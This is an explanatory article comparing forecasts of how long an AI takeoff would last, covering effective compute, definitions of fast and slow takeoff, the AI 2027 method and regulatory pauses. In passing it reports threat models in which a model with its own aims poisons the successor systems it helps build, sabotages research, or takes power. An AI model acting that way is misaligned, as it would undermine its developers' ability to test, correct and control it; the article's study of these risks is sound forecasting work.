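# How long an AI takeoff would last: the case for months and the case against less than a month

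## What is an AI takeoff, and why does its length matter?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them at almost every intellectual task. Forecasts of its length range from days to decades, partly because people disagree about how AI research works and partly because they use the same words for different things.

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need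 to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument, which an account on Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", does not establish how long a takeoff would last. Good gave no figure for how long a machine takes to design its successor, and no reason why each successor should be as big an improvement as the last. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the endless series fits inside two years. If every redesign takes a year, ten of them take ten years. And if good ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the process slows down and fades.

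### One turn of the loop

Good's loop starts with a machine that is already smarter than any human. A weaker version of the loop is running at AI companies today, because AI does part of the work of building the next AI.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if the company filtered repetitive pages out of its training text. A person or an AI agent writes the filtering code. The company then trains a few small models with the filter and a few without, and compares them. Ideas that help small models sometimes do nothing for large ones, so the company usually needs to repeat a promising experiment at a larger size. If the gain holds up, the company includes the filter in its next large training run, along with dozens of other changes. That run produces a new model, which the company trains further and tests. Its staff then start using the model to work on the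 next batch of ideas.

AI already does much of the middle of this sequence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. It also describes a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. A group of Claude agents, working for a combined 800 hours, recovered 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic still sees a human advantage in choosing what to work on. The company has also found that speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to another. Once Claude was writing most of the code, the bottleneck was human review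 of that code.

The large training run is the slowest step and can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much.

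If AI could do every step of AI research, the main change would be the number of workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a margin of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which could easily be wrong, and 20 million researchers sharing one set of computers would slow each other down. But even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

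### Hardware, software and the year of progress

AI improves because companies use more and better chips, and because they make better use of the chips they have. This better use is called software progress, and it includes improvements in algorithms, training data and training methods as well as code.

A feedback loop can run through hardware or software, but the software loop can run faster. A better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed in a data centre, which takes years. A better training method is just code, so the company can use it the same day, and once it has produced a better model, that model can start working on the next improvement. This is why most arguments for a takeoff lasting months concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own software while the stock of hardware stays about the same.

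Researchers combine the two sources into a measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computing power, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimated that computing power was growing about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about 6.3-fold. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about 28-fold a year. Because these factors compound quickly, people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A 28-fold gain is about 1.45 orders of magnitude, 0.65 from hardware and 0.8 from software. "One year of progress" means a gain of this size, which is what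 AI made in one calendar year at the pace of the early 2020s.

With hardware held fixed, software progress at its old pace would take about 1.8 years to deliver the same 1.45 orders of magnitude. If AI researchers made software progress ten times faster, it would take nine and a half weeks. Some authors count only the software part of a year's progress, which a tenfold speed-up would compress into about five weeks, the figure Chan and colleagues give. The two answers differ by almost a factor of two, so it matters which measure a forecast uses.

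These growth rates are all uncertain. Epoch AI estimates software progress at roughly tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Hardware growth is easier to observe. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's as growing threefold.

Treating hardware and software as separate factors is also a problem, because some software improvements help more in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. So some apparent software progress may have come from companies buying more chips, and software might advance more slowly than its record suggests once the number of chips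 stops growing.

### What counts as fast

The best-known classification of takeoffs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts them by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

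The usual meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have changed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes the classic fast view as one in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research. In the view Cotra labels slow, the world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.

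| | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | minutes to days | months or years | decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days, weeks or months | no such class | years or decades |
| Cotra | months | no such class | years |

A takeoff of eight months from human level to superintelligence is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for nearly everyone writing today. Someone who reads "fast takeoff" in a recent forecast and thinks of Bostrom's minutes to days will be off by a factor of a hundred or more. Bostrom's classes also leave out takeoffs of about three weeks, which are too long for "minutes to days" and too short for "months", though people now argue over takeoffs of about that length. It is safer to give the length in calendar time and name the levels of ability at which the takeoff starts and ends.

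An estimate of a takeoff's length depends on the levels of AI capability chosen as its start and end. Cotra observes that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. If the takeoff is measured from a weaker AI, it is longer, even though the expected course of events is the same.

### When it starts, how long it lasts, how smooth it is

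A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of such forecasts for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put the arrival of AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. A timeline doesn't specify how long a takeoff would last. One person can expect human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later, while another expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence within months. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now hold a view like the first, expecting AGI soon and then a very slow transformation of the world, or none.

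A takeoff's smoothness is separate from its length. A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through all the intermediate levels without a sudden jump, but it can still be short. If effective compute doubled every two weeks, no two-week period would bring a sudden jump, but after twenty weeks and ten doublings, effective compute would have grown about a thousandfold. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and long, with one sudden breakthrough followed by years of slow improvement.

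The term "slow takeoff" can be misleading about duration. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, records a definition from the researcher Paul Christiano under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This sets the order of events and guarantees some warning, in the form of several years of extraordinary growth, but it sets no minimum length for the later stages. A forum discussion titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* produced the sensible suggestion of saying "long duration" and "short duration" when one means duration.

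### What the length changes in practice

First, the length of a takeoff affects how closely people can examine each new model. If every model helps to build its successor, a flaw that goes unnoticed in one can carry over into the next, and Chan and colleagues warn that a model with aims of its own could deliberately "poison" the systems it helps to develop. A takeoff that passes through ten generations of models would leave about five weeks to test each one if it lasted a year, but only three days if it lasted a month. A three-month training run would not fit into a month, so a takeoff that short would have to come from much shorter runs or from repeated changes to existing models, and it might not be obvious to outsiders that a new generation had appeared.

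More time would also allow better safety research. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that researchers now have to prepare for systems whose form they can only guess at. In a slow takeoff they could study near-human AI directly, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public alarm might lead to hundreds of times as much research. Those multiples are guesses, but the direction is hard to dispute. A slow takeoff also has drawbacks. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* notes that mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and a long takeoff could mean years in which AI can displace most workers while institutions are still unprepared.

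A lead over rivals also matters more in a shorter takeoff. If AI takes years to transform technology, a country six months ahead of its rivals has a modest advantage. In the fast case that Cotra describes, a six-month lead could put it centuries ahead in weapons technology.

The length of a takeoff matters most plainly for governments, whose procedures take time however fast AI improves. Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments of AI would be too slow if transformative systems emerge in the late 2020s, and want officials to track many indicators in real time. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Anthropic would like the world to be able to slow or pause frontier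 AI development, with each leading developer able to verify that those in other companies and countries had done so. The arms-control regimes it cites as precedents took decades to build, so in a takeoff lasting months governments would have to rely on whatever arrangements existed when it began.

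## How long do forecasters expect takeoff to last, and from which point to which?

Most explicit forecasts since 2023 have a median of between one and four years, with a sizeable chance of less than one year. But the forecasters measure from different starting points to different end points. Some start when AI can do a fifth of the economy's mental work, some when it can replace a company's programmers, and some when it matches a human expert.

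### From a fifth of the economy's tasks to all of them

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model in which takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value. It ends when AI could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. Both points depend on what AI is able to do, whether or not any firm uses it.

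Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave this takeoff about a 10% chance of lasting less than three months, a 25% chance of less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten years. Davidson warned that these estimates were not settled, especially the one for three months.

The model's estimate depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do a fifth of them, and on how quickly effective compute grows along the way. Davidson's best guess was that it takes 10,000 times as much. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold.

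The distance could be much shorter. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and training a language model three times larger on proportionally more data takes about ten times the compute. If no amount of training would let a chimpanzee do a fifth of human tasks, the whole distance might be a factor of ten in compute. Covering that distance would take 17 months at the slower speed and six months at the faster one.

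But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI is much better at some tasks than others. It might do a fifth of the economy's tasks through memory, speed and tirelessness, and still be a long way from doing the rest. Davidson points out that most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and that machines may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that don't come close to automating 100%.

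AI also speeds up its own improvement during takeoff. Davidson guessed that at the starting point AI would do 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks, and in Davidson's simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson gave a second set of figures that counts only the tasks in AI research, from 20% of them to 100%. This takeoff had a 10% chance of lasting less than a year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten, so its median is between three and ten years, compared with three years for the whole economy. It takes longer because Davidson expected AI research to be among the easier kinds of work to automate. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it is already doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress is fast. Measuring from 20% of AI research therefore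 includes an earlier, slower period.

The figures also depend on how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's median estimate was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. If it would take 10^31 instead, the chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of the economy's tasks in less than a year rises from 25% to 40%, and the chance that it takes less than three years rises from 50% to 70%. If AGI is easy to build, the last tasks are probably not much harder than the first, and companies can still speed up progress by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson thought in 2023 that AGI was unlikely by 2030, so the faster figures probably deserve more weight for anyone who now expects it sooner.

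Davidson also guessed that the more familiar gap, from AGI to superintelligence, would last less than a year, because a company with AGI would have a huge amount of AI labour to put into research. So in the same year, Davidson gave about three years for one definition of takeoff and less than one year for another.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, takeoff starts when an AI company develops a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but thirty times faster and in many copies. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, which the group later defined as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

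*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the AI 2027 scenario as a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The group behind the scenario estimated how long each step would take human researchers, then allowed for the speed-up from AI. When Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with real events, they found AI progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or roughly a year and a half. This adjustment is crude, because the length of a takeoff depends mostly on how much AI speeds up research once it can do all the coding, and progress in 2025 is weak evidence about that.

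In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted a slower takeoff, with only a 38% chance of one as fast as the old model's median. In Lifland's version, takeoff starts with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and ends with superintelligence. The model gave a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland's own median is therefore between one and three years.

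Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also adjusted the model's forecast towards shorter takeoffs, but he trusted the model less on the length of takeoff than on dates. He expected little new evidence about takeoff within the following year, and thought the choice of model mattered more than any one number in it.

By 2026 the group was also describing takeoff with an earlier endpoint, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that going from an automated coder to TED-AI would take 1.5 years at full speed. This is shorter than Lifland's range partly because TED-AI comes before superintelligence.

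The group revised its forecasting model again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that earlier versions left out the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from a new algorithm. Including this time made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, worried that the model might be missing other delays of this kind, so Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length. To allow for faster chip production, which would rule out some very long takeoffs, Halstead also gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Halstead chose these round numbers by judgement, and they most affect the very short and very long takeoffs, where the model is least reliable.

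### The disputed last stretch

People disagree most about the part of this takeoff that comes after AI can do all of AI research. The AI Futures Project calls an AI at that level a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR. An AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The group expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly. After evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects TED-AI or superintelligence soon after SAR, because a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. The time from SAR to superintelligence varied much more in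 the group's December 2025 simulations. Some runs took months, but in others the acceleration died out, and AI reached superintelligence only after the company had acquired more computing power.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the group treats TED-AI as just another milestone in AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from law, medicine or management to beat the best people in those fields, and faster AI research doesn't necessarily make that data available sooner. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it.

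*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model to include the hard-to-train skill of judging whether a good experimental score will translate into real value. If AI improves at this skill as quickly as it improves at the rest of research, the adapted model reaches TED-AI in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the model reaches TED-AI 20 months later, in February 2029. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose between the two versions.

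Writers also use the terms for the end of takeoff loosely. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both a SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI in 2027 as a forecast of superintelligence that year. By the AI Futures Project's definitions, a SAR could still be well short of superintelligence. A headline about "superintelligence in 2027" could therefore refer to the beginning, middle or end of takeoff as the project defines it.

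### From expert to better than any genius

*My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts how long AI will take to go from roughly expert level to above the top geniuses. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. Bostrom measures a similar interval, but his endpoint, radical superintelligence, is a higher bar than being better than any genius.

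The essay's main argument is that AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level in many fields within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. Recursive self-improvement (Good's loop) could further shorten the time from expert to genius.

Chess and Go are less reassuring examples than they look, because both games have a definite winner and a program can play itself millions of times. Tadepalli's worry about data applies to most other fields. A median of four years, with a 25% chance of more than ten, seems a reasonable way to express that uncertainty.

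The essay's median estimate for how long human-level AI will take to spread through the economy is longer than its median for this gap. In most of the futures it considers, superhuman AI exists before people have finished adopting human-level AI.

### How far AI gets in one year

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, forecasts how much progress would occur in a fixed period: the year after AI becomes able to do all of a company's AI research. Greenblatt's median forecast, made in 2025, is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, over that period. That is five years of progress at the rate Greenblatt took as normal, about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance to growth of less than 2.5 orders of magnitude, about two years of progress, and a 25% chance to growth of more than 12.

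Greenblatt starts the estimate by supposing that a company uses a sixth of its computing power for AI researchers, enough to run 15,000 copies at 60 times human speed. The company's human staff of about 3,000 is equivalent to about 600 of the very best researchers, and the AI workforce is 25 times as large as that. Extra workers get in each other's way, so Greenblatt raises 25 to the power of 0.55, which gives about 6. Multiplying this by the speed of 60 gives about 350 times as much useful labour as the human staff provides.

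Research also needs computing power for experiments, and its supply has hardly changed. Greenblatt assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so progress speeds up by a factor of about 19, the square root of 350. Greenblatt's median estimate is slightly lower, at about 15.

If progress stayed 15 times faster for the whole year, software alone would contribute nearly ten orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's median is six because he expects progress to accelerate at first as the AI researchers get better, and then to slow down as they run out of improvements they can find with experiments that use little compute.

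It is hard to say what a million times more effective compute would mean in practice, but Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase gives three times as many copies, makes each copy 1.25 times faster, and raises its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations of the variation among people in a profession. By this estimate, the full millionfold increase would take AI from slightly below the best human researchers to about six standard deviations above them. For comparison, the best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median.

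This allows a rough comparison with the AI Futures Project, which puts superintelligence twice as far above the best person as the best person is above the median. That distance is about ten standard deviations on Greenblatt's scale, and in Greenblatt's median forecast AI would cover a little more than half of it in a year. Covering all of it would take about nine orders of magnitude, so these figures imply a chance of between a quarter and a half that AI goes from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within a year. The scale is shaky this far beyond human ability, and Greenblatt attaches "huge error bars" to the 1.2 figure.

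### Clocks in the outside world

Christiano's 2018 definition of takeoff is based on the growth of world output. Davidson's work suggests why takeoff could last much longer by this measure than by AI's abilities. Davidson expected about three years between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. But for AI that reliably does what people want, Davidson expected about ten years between firms using it for 20% of tasks and using it for more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth, workers would resist being replaced, and people would be slow to hand over important decisions.

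AI's economic impact could also catch up with its capabilities suddenly. A company might keep its best AI for its own research until that AI far exceeds human ability, and then release it all at once. Davidson also thought that AI with its own aims could have a sudden impact once it became able to take power, because human decisions about where to use it would no longer hold it back.

Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average rate at which people have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the last 20 years. Cotra asks how many years of progress at that rate each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. This avoids deciding what counts as AGI or superintelligence, terms Cotra calls "very slippery".

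On the fast view, AI improves its own software for months while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself quickly until robots and automated factories can build more of the hardware it runs on, so physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, over several years. People who expect no takeoff at all think automated science might speed progress up modestly, or just stop it from slowing down.

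Cotra's measure of takeoff has no median forecast. It tracks new physical technology, which matters directly because it includes new weapons. But on the fast view it gives almost no warning, because the physical signs appear only after the software takeoff is over.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster and date | Start | End | Median length | Spread | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
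| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level machine intelligence | Radical superintelligence | None: a classification | Classes from minutes to centuries | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | 3 years | 10% under 3 months, 25% under 1 year, 80% under 10 years | AGI by 2100 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of AI research tasks | AI can do 100% | Between 3 and 10 years | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3 years, 70% under 10 years | AGI by 2100 |
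| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than 1 year (best guess) | Not stated | Nobody chooses to slow down |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Within 2027 (a scenario) | Not applicable | The events of the scenario |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years | Unclear whether slowdowns count |
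| AI Futures Project, 2026, as reported by Gan | Automated coder | TED-AI | 1.5 years (single estimate) | Not stated | Full speed |
| *My AI Opinions*, 2026 | Roughly expert level | Above the top geniuses | 4 years | 25% under 1 year, 75% under 10 years | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | One year later | Fixed at 1 year: 6 orders of magnitude | Middle half of the probability: 2.5 to 12 orders of magnitude | Around 2029, full speed, computing power grows 3.5-fold |
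| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in 4 years | World output doubles in 1 year | None: a definition | Not applicable | None |
| Cotra, February 2026 | AI does all the intellectual work of science | Technology centuries ahead | None: months if fast, years if slow | Not stated | AI automates science in 2028 |

Forecasts with a median of less than about a year start from an AI that is already very capable, while most with a median of three years or more start from a weaker one. The exception is *My AI Opinions*, which starts at expert level and still has a median of four years. Its author probably disagrees with Davidson about how quickly AI would improve, not just about which period to measure.

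### One takeoff, several lengths

An invented example shows how much the choice of clock can matter. Suppose events unfold like this, counting in months from the point when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks:

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks |
| 20 | Automated coder |
| 29 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) |
| 33 | TED-AI |
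| 37 | Superintelligence |
| 96 | End of the first year in which world output doubles |

Forecasters can agree about every event in the table and still report different lengths for takeoff, because they choose different start and end points. Takeoff lasts 4 months from SAR to TED-AI, 13 months from automated coder to TED-AI, and 17 months from automated coder to superintelligence. By Davidson's definition, it lasts two years and nine months, if TED-AI is taken as the point where AI can do every task. If takeoff ends only when the economy doubles within a year, it continues for more than five years after TED-AI arrives.

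The starting point usually matters more than the end, because progress speeds up along the way. Gan's model makes it possible to see by how much. It measures capability on a scale from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at TED-AI. Computing power grows fourfold a year, and research speed grows with its square root, so extra computing power makes research twice as fast each year. Better AI makes research up to ten times faster by the end. If F is the level of capability and t is the time in years, the pace of progress at any moment is proportional to:

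10^F × 2^t

In an 18-month takeoff, the first quarter of the scale takes about 11 months and the last quarter takes about one. Someone who starts the clock a quarter of the way up would therefore report seven months, while someone who stops it a quarter of the way before the end would still report 17. Gan chose the scale for convenience, so "a quarter of the way" doesn't correspond to any particular skill. But the same pattern appears in any takeoff that accelerates strongly, so a vague definition of the start can distort a forecast more than a vague definition of superintelligence.

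### Why subtracting two dates does not give the length

Many forecasters publish a median date for each milestone but no median length for the gap between them. Subtracting one date from the other can give a badly wrong estimate of that length.

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Automated coder | Length of takeoff | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 6 years | 2033 |
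| B | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |
| C | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 |

The median takeoff length is one year, even though the median dates for the automated coder and TED-AI, 2029 and 2032, are three years apart. This is because the two median dates come from different futures, with the middle starting date in B and the middle finishing date in C.

Subtracting the medians can also underestimate the length of takeoff. If the three takeoffs instead last three years, six months and three years, TED-AI arrives in 2030, mid-2029 and 2034. Subtracting the medians then gives one year, but the median length is three years.

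Lifland's forecasts from the winter of 2025–26 may be a real example of how subtracting median dates can mislead. The median dates were mid-2032 for the automated coder and the start of 2035 for TED-AI, two and a half years apart. For the longer period to superintelligence, Lifland gave a 30% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three. If the probability is spread evenly between one and three years, the median for that longer period is about two years and four months, which is less than the gap between the two dates.

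Subtracting one median date from another is even less reliable when the dates come from different methods. In November 2026, ronbodkin gave July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI. One version of the group's model, restricted to match the measured speed-up, gave February 2027 for SAR, which would make the gap five months. The group's simpler calculation gave July or September 2027, which would make the gap zero or minus two months. To forecast the length, the group has to measure the gap within each simulated future and then take the median of those gaps.

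Surveys carry a similar risk. The large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people also had a median of 2116 under a different definition. A 69-year gap caused by the definition would be much larger than any takeoff calculated from such dates.

### What if somebody slows down?

Most of the recent figures describe how fast takeoff could go if nobody held it back. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project had previously been unclear about this, because its supplementary material implied an allowance for slowdowns but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Greenblatt's estimate likewise assumes that the company wants to go as fast as possible and that neither its staff nor its AI sabotages the work.

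One reason Davidson gives for a long takeoff is that people might become worried once AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, and choose to slow down. Davidson's median of three years therefore includes some chance of deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project's 18 months includes none, so the gap between the two forecasts is larger than it would be if both assumed full speed.

Forecasters have practical reasons to leave slowdowns out. Forecasting politics requires different knowledge from forecasting research, and a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what would happen if it didn't. But the resulting number describes a takeoff without slowdowns, and people often quote it as a prediction of what will happen.

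Regulation could lengthen takeoff substantially. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several rules for US companies. One would pause improvements to the most advanced models. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, which would weaken the feedback that makes takeoff fast. Gan considers a regulator that can delay takeoff by about 12 months before a foreign rival catches up. A takeoff from automated coder to TED-AI that would otherwise take 18 months could then last up to 30.

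A one-year pause might lengthen takeoff by less than a year. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a company that stopped at the automated coder for 12 months and then returned to its usual way of working would need only about 11 more months to reach TED-AI, for a total of 23 months, five more than without the pause. To delay TED-AI by the full year, a regulator would have to limit how much computing power the company could use for research afterwards. In Gan's own version, the company restarts with an eighth of its computing power on this research instead of half, which keeps it exactly a year behind the original schedule.

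Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave only a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Adding the panel's full forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. This delay can't simply be added to the length of takeoff, because a pause would lengthen takeoff only if it came after AI automates coding. An earlier pause would postpone the whole takeoff.

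## How does the AI 2027 method turn decades of human research into months?

In *AI 2027*, an AI company goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in about nine months. The calculation behind the scenario implies that human researchers without AI would need more than a century to make the same progress.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split this takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. For each gap, they estimated how long people would need on their own and how much AI would speed up the work. They assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no more computing power after that, so all further progress has to come from software.

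### The four milestones

A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing power could run thirty AI agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. The agents write, run and monitor experiments, but people still decide which ones to run.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

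A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is as fast and numerous as a SAR but far more skilled. By definition, it is twice as many doublings above the company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a SIAR's work would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings).

Superintelligence applies a similar test to every cognitive task, and compares the AI with a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

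The table gives the forecast's main inputs and the resulting dates. The progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research achieves what would otherwise take five weeks.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Human-only time to next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | None | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 |
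| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 19 years | 25 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | None | 2,000 |

The interval for superintelligence runs from three months to more than seventy years after the superhuman coder. Even this interval is too narrow, because the simulation varied the human-only times but treated the multipliers as known.

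### How long people would need on their own

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by considering what the coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it lacks nothing, since it is hard to predict which skills will be difficult to train, and coding might be the last of these skills to be learned. They gave a 25% chance that the company would need only new training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years.

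In another 30% of cases, the exercises would also need more computing power than the company has, so it would have to wait about five years for better algorithms to reduce the amount needed. In the remaining 30%, the company would face an unsolved scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from much less data. The guess for this is also about five years, because researchers on game-playing AI had overcome many such barriers within a decade. Excluding the 15% chance of no gap, the combined estimate has a median of four years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

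AI 2027 calculates the 19 years from SAR to SIAR with a formula. It assumes that the field will have done about ten years of research, at the 2025 level of effort, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. People would then need another five years to bring AI to the best researcher's level, which would increase total research from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5.

A SIAR is twice that distance above the best researcher, so total research has to grow 1.5-fold two more times, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to almost 34. That is about 19 years of additional work.

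They put the distance from SIAR to superintelligence at one and a half times the distance from SAR to SIAR. About a third of this covers extending the AI's superiority from AI research to every other cognitive task. That is a small allowance for fields such as law, medicine and management, and Tadepalli's worry about missing data applies to it. With median inputs, the formula gives about 80 years of human research. The simulation, which varied the inputs together, gave a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves thought the upper end was probably too high.

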